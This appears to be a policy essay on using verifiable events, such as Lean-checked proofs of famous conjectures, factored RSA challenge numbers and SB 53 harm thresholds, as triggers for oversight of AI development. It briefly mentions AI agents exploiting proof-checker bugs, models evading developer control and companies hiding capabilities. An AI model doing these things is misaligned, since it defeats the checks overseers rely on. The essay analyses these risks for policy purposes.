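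In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Paulson objected that he knew of no case where a separate checker had caught an error the main one had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda, a separate checker, had caught them all. Lean now comes with four extra checkers. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof of its own consistency, according to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner describes how he created con-leche and says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

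A trigger that fired as soon as Lean accepted a proof would have given a false alarm in July that lasted about three days. The trigger could instead wait a week and require several up-to-date checkers to agree, much as the Korean circuit breaker waits a minute in case a price is wrong.

### A list of open problems

Suppose that in January 2026 several governments had listed three open problems and agreed on a response if anyone published a formal proof or disproof of any of them:

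- The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread.
- The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, limits how long a wave can stay sharply focused.
- The smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions says that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere also has the same smooth structure.

Listing the problems in advance prevents a company from later picking only the ones its model solved. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372 of them, or 9%.

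The trigger would have fired three times in six weeks. The dates for local smoothing come from OpenAI's account, as reported in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026). The dates for the four-dimensional problem come from GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

| Problem | Company had the result | Public release | Outcome |
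|---|---|---|---|
| Local smoothing | 18 October | 26 October | Proved |
| Riemann hypothesis | 16 November | 20 November | Proved |
| Smooth Poincaré, four dimensions | By 4 December | By 5 December | Disproved |

OpenAI's papers on the four-dimensional problem claim infinitely many exceptions, but Lean has verified only one. One exception is enough to disprove the conjecture, so the broader claim would not have affected the trigger.

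The Riemann proof is the hardest test, because it came without a paper. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released 17 million lines of Lean code that he produced with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that a prose version ran past 250,000 pages and that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole argument.

It didn't matter for the check. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) recorded that nanoda and con-leche had both accepted the proof by that evening. Con-leche took under four minutes on a large machine, and Sutherland posted the files so others could repeat the test. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. Two programs had confirmed that the theorem matched the statement already in Mathlib, Lean's shared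 library. Because experts had vetted that statement independently of the proof, Alpöge couldn't have substituted an easier one.

Anyone drawing up a list should therefore write the formal statements first, which is harder for some problems than others. According to Xena, one attempt just to state the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

The rule would also have to specify which checks count. On 22 November, a few slow checks were still running on the Riemann proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, had not recognised it by 25 November, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026). The institute's rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, so a trigger based on the prize could not fire before late 2028. One based on Lean would have fired within a day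 or so.

Results without a formal proof still depend on experts' judgement. In October OpenAI also announced a mathematical foundation for Yang–Mills theory, which describes forces between particles. 杨 reports that specialists, including a Nobel laureate in physics, were reviewing it.

### Arguments about human help

Once the Riemann proof had been checked, people argued about who deserved the credit. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result amazing but insisted that current AI could not have found it alone, because Alpöge had guided the work for months. Alpöge's letter supports both sides. He says that he chose the setting from which the proof developed, and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

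A proof checker can't determine how much help a model had with a proof. Leech and colleagues found that only ten proofs in OpenAI's October release came with the prompts staff had used, so outsiders can't tell how much help the model had on the others. There had already been a dispute over credit in September, when the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working with Alpöge, complained about OpenAI's conduct after both groups had used similar approaches to related problems, according to Willison.

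A trigger that required an AI to solve a problem "without substantial human help" would therefore be open to the kind of dispute that the word "disorderly" caused in the nickel case. The rule could avoid this by counting a proof no matter who found it, just as a circuit breaker halts trading no matter why prices fell. But then a human proof would set it off too. That is a real possibility, since Alessandro Maria Masullo has a 940-page manuscript on a separate approach to the Riemann hypothesis, although he says it is far from ready.

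Such false alarms should be rare. The Clay Institute listed seven problems in 2000, and people solved one over the next 25 years. At that rate, people would have roughly a 0.6% chance of solving any given problem each year, and about a 6% chance of solving one on a list of ten. That risk would be tolerable if the response were an inspection.

### Factoring a challenge number

In RSA, a widely used code, the owner of a key multiplies two secret prime numbers and publishes the product. The multiplication is easy, but recovering the primes from the product is hard. Anyone who recovers them can read messages encrypted for the owner and forge the owner's signature.

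Take 8,051. Somebody looking for its factors could try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and would succeed with the 23rd prime, 83. Checking the answer takes one multiplication:

83 × 97 = 8,051

Finding a large number's factors takes far more computing than checking them, and the gap grows with the number's size. A laptop can check the factors of a 1,024-bit key, which has about 309 digits, in a fraction of a second. In 2020, six researchers needed about 2,700 years of processor time, spread over many machines, to factor a smaller, 829-bit number. That number came from a contest that the company RSA Laboratories ran from 1991 to 2007.

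Such a number makes a good trigger only if nobody knows its factors beforehand. RSA Laboratories said it had destroyed its records of the primes, but the public could not check this. Several organisations could instead generate the number jointly so that none of them ever knew the factors.

Existing proposals of this kind mostly concern quantum computers, which could break RSA and similar codes. *Protecting Quantum Procrastinators with Signature Lifting* (Or Sattath and Shai Wyborski, 2023) discusses a "quantum canary" for cryptocurrencies, a prize puzzle that an early quantum computer could solve. Solving it would warn everyone and trigger stricter rules. For AI, *Artificial Canaries* (Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a method for experts to identify milestones that would give early warning of larger changes, but it doesn't single out factoring large numbers, which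 would break RSA.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA within weeks, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026). One gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring many keys in bulk. A challenge to factor a single number might have missed both, because forging a signature need not reveal any factors, and a method that saves work across thousands of keys may still leave each one hard to break alone. A challenge would have to cover several kinds of attack, and would still detect only those its designers had thought of.

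### Faking and withholding

Proofs and factors are excellent protection against a company claiming an ability it doesn't have. They don't protect against a company hiding an ability, because a proof kept on the company's own servers doesn't set off the trigger.

The table of open problems contains two short delays of this kind, eight days for local smoothing and four for the Riemann hypothesis. Both were harmless, and there can be good reasons to wait. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that Buckmaster held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it. But OpenAI and Anthropic both used models that the public could not examine. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits an internal model for the company's October results, and Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, says that Alpöge used an unreleased Anthropic model.

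Companies publish proofs now because proving a famous theorem brings prestige. If publication led to a pause, they would have reason to keep their proofs secret or avoid the listed problems, whereas traders cannot hide a fall in the S&P 500.

Companies can also have a good reason to keep cryptographic findings secret. On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* said the companies had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They had told the US government about the weaknesses, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked them to pause this research, but the statement announced no pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure and against slowing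 the work, because others may make the same discoveries.

The secrecy is sensible, since publishing an attack before people have replaced the vulnerable code would help criminals. But it means outsiders must rely on the companies' own account of how serious the findings are. A company could prove it can factor a challenge number by publishing the factors without revealing its method, though rivals and criminals would still learn that a method exists. A legal duty to report such results privately to a regulator would help more, but the regulator would depend on the company's honesty or on whistleblowers.

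### Deaths and financial damage

A company can't easily hide a disaster. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by numerical thresholds. In a single incident, a frontier model must materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also do one of several things, such as give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's control. The law doesn't order a pause when an incident reaches either threshold.

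Deaths from a disaster can be hard to count. After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in September 2017, the official death toll stood at 64 until August 2018, when Puerto Rico's government adopted a university's estimate of 2,975. The first figure left out most people who had died later because they lacked power or medical care. President Trump rejected the new one. A trigger set at 1,000 deaths would have fired eleven months after the storm, amid a political dispute.

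It can take even longer to agree on the cause. In 2017 the NotPetya malware disabled tens of thousands of computers at the drug company Merck, which claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers. Several refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war, which their policies excluded. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, and the last insurers settled in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack.

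SB 53's definition would allow similar arguments. Suppose a criminal group uses a model to write a third of the code for an attack that kills 60 people. The developer could say that the model did not "materially contribute", or that the law excludes the case because the group could have found the same information elsewhere. The harm must also come from a single incident, so two thousand separate frauds of $1 million each would not reach the threshold, despite doing $2 billion of damage.

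### Whether the checkable events track danger

Damage is by definition evidence of danger, but a trigger based on it would act only after people have been hurt. Such a trigger could justify a response to a series of moderate accidents, but it would not help if the first accident were too large to recover from.

People disagree about what such a proof implies about AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that this was the problem people had most often named in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He argues that the methods should extend to anything with a definite test, including improving AI itself, and compares the result to a company announcing a huge stock of uranium that is only partly enriched. Marcus replies that mathematics is a special case, because Lean and its library give a model instant, reliable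 feedback that is missing in medicine and business. He likens the proof to Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997.

Marcus is right that a theorem harms nobody and is little evidence of, for example, a model's skill with pathogens. But his argument is weakest for AI research, where the worry is greatest, because much of that research does have automatic tests, such as whether a program runs faster or a model's loss falls. A proof is therefore some evidence that a model can speed up AI development, but hardly any evidence about whether it will follow its developer's intentions.

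A trigger tied to the Riemann hypothesis would also have gone off without the warning traders get when they watch an index approach its threshold, so nobody could have prepared for the response. According to Anthropic, a request in August to prove the hypothesis led Claude only to a related result. A week before the November announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035. Easier problems might give earlier notice, but many can be solved at once. OpenAI's release of 6 October included apparent solutions to 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems had ranked as most important, by Leech and colleagues' count. If the trigger had been set at ten solutions, that release would have reached nine times the threshold on the first day.

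Broken codes are more closely linked to harm than formal proofs are, because the same method that factors a challenge number could expose bank transfers or medical records. A responsible company is also most likely to keep this kind of result secret. A published challenge would reveal a break by a company that wanted to show off its model or a researcher who wanted the prize, but not one by a government that was secretly reading other people's messages.
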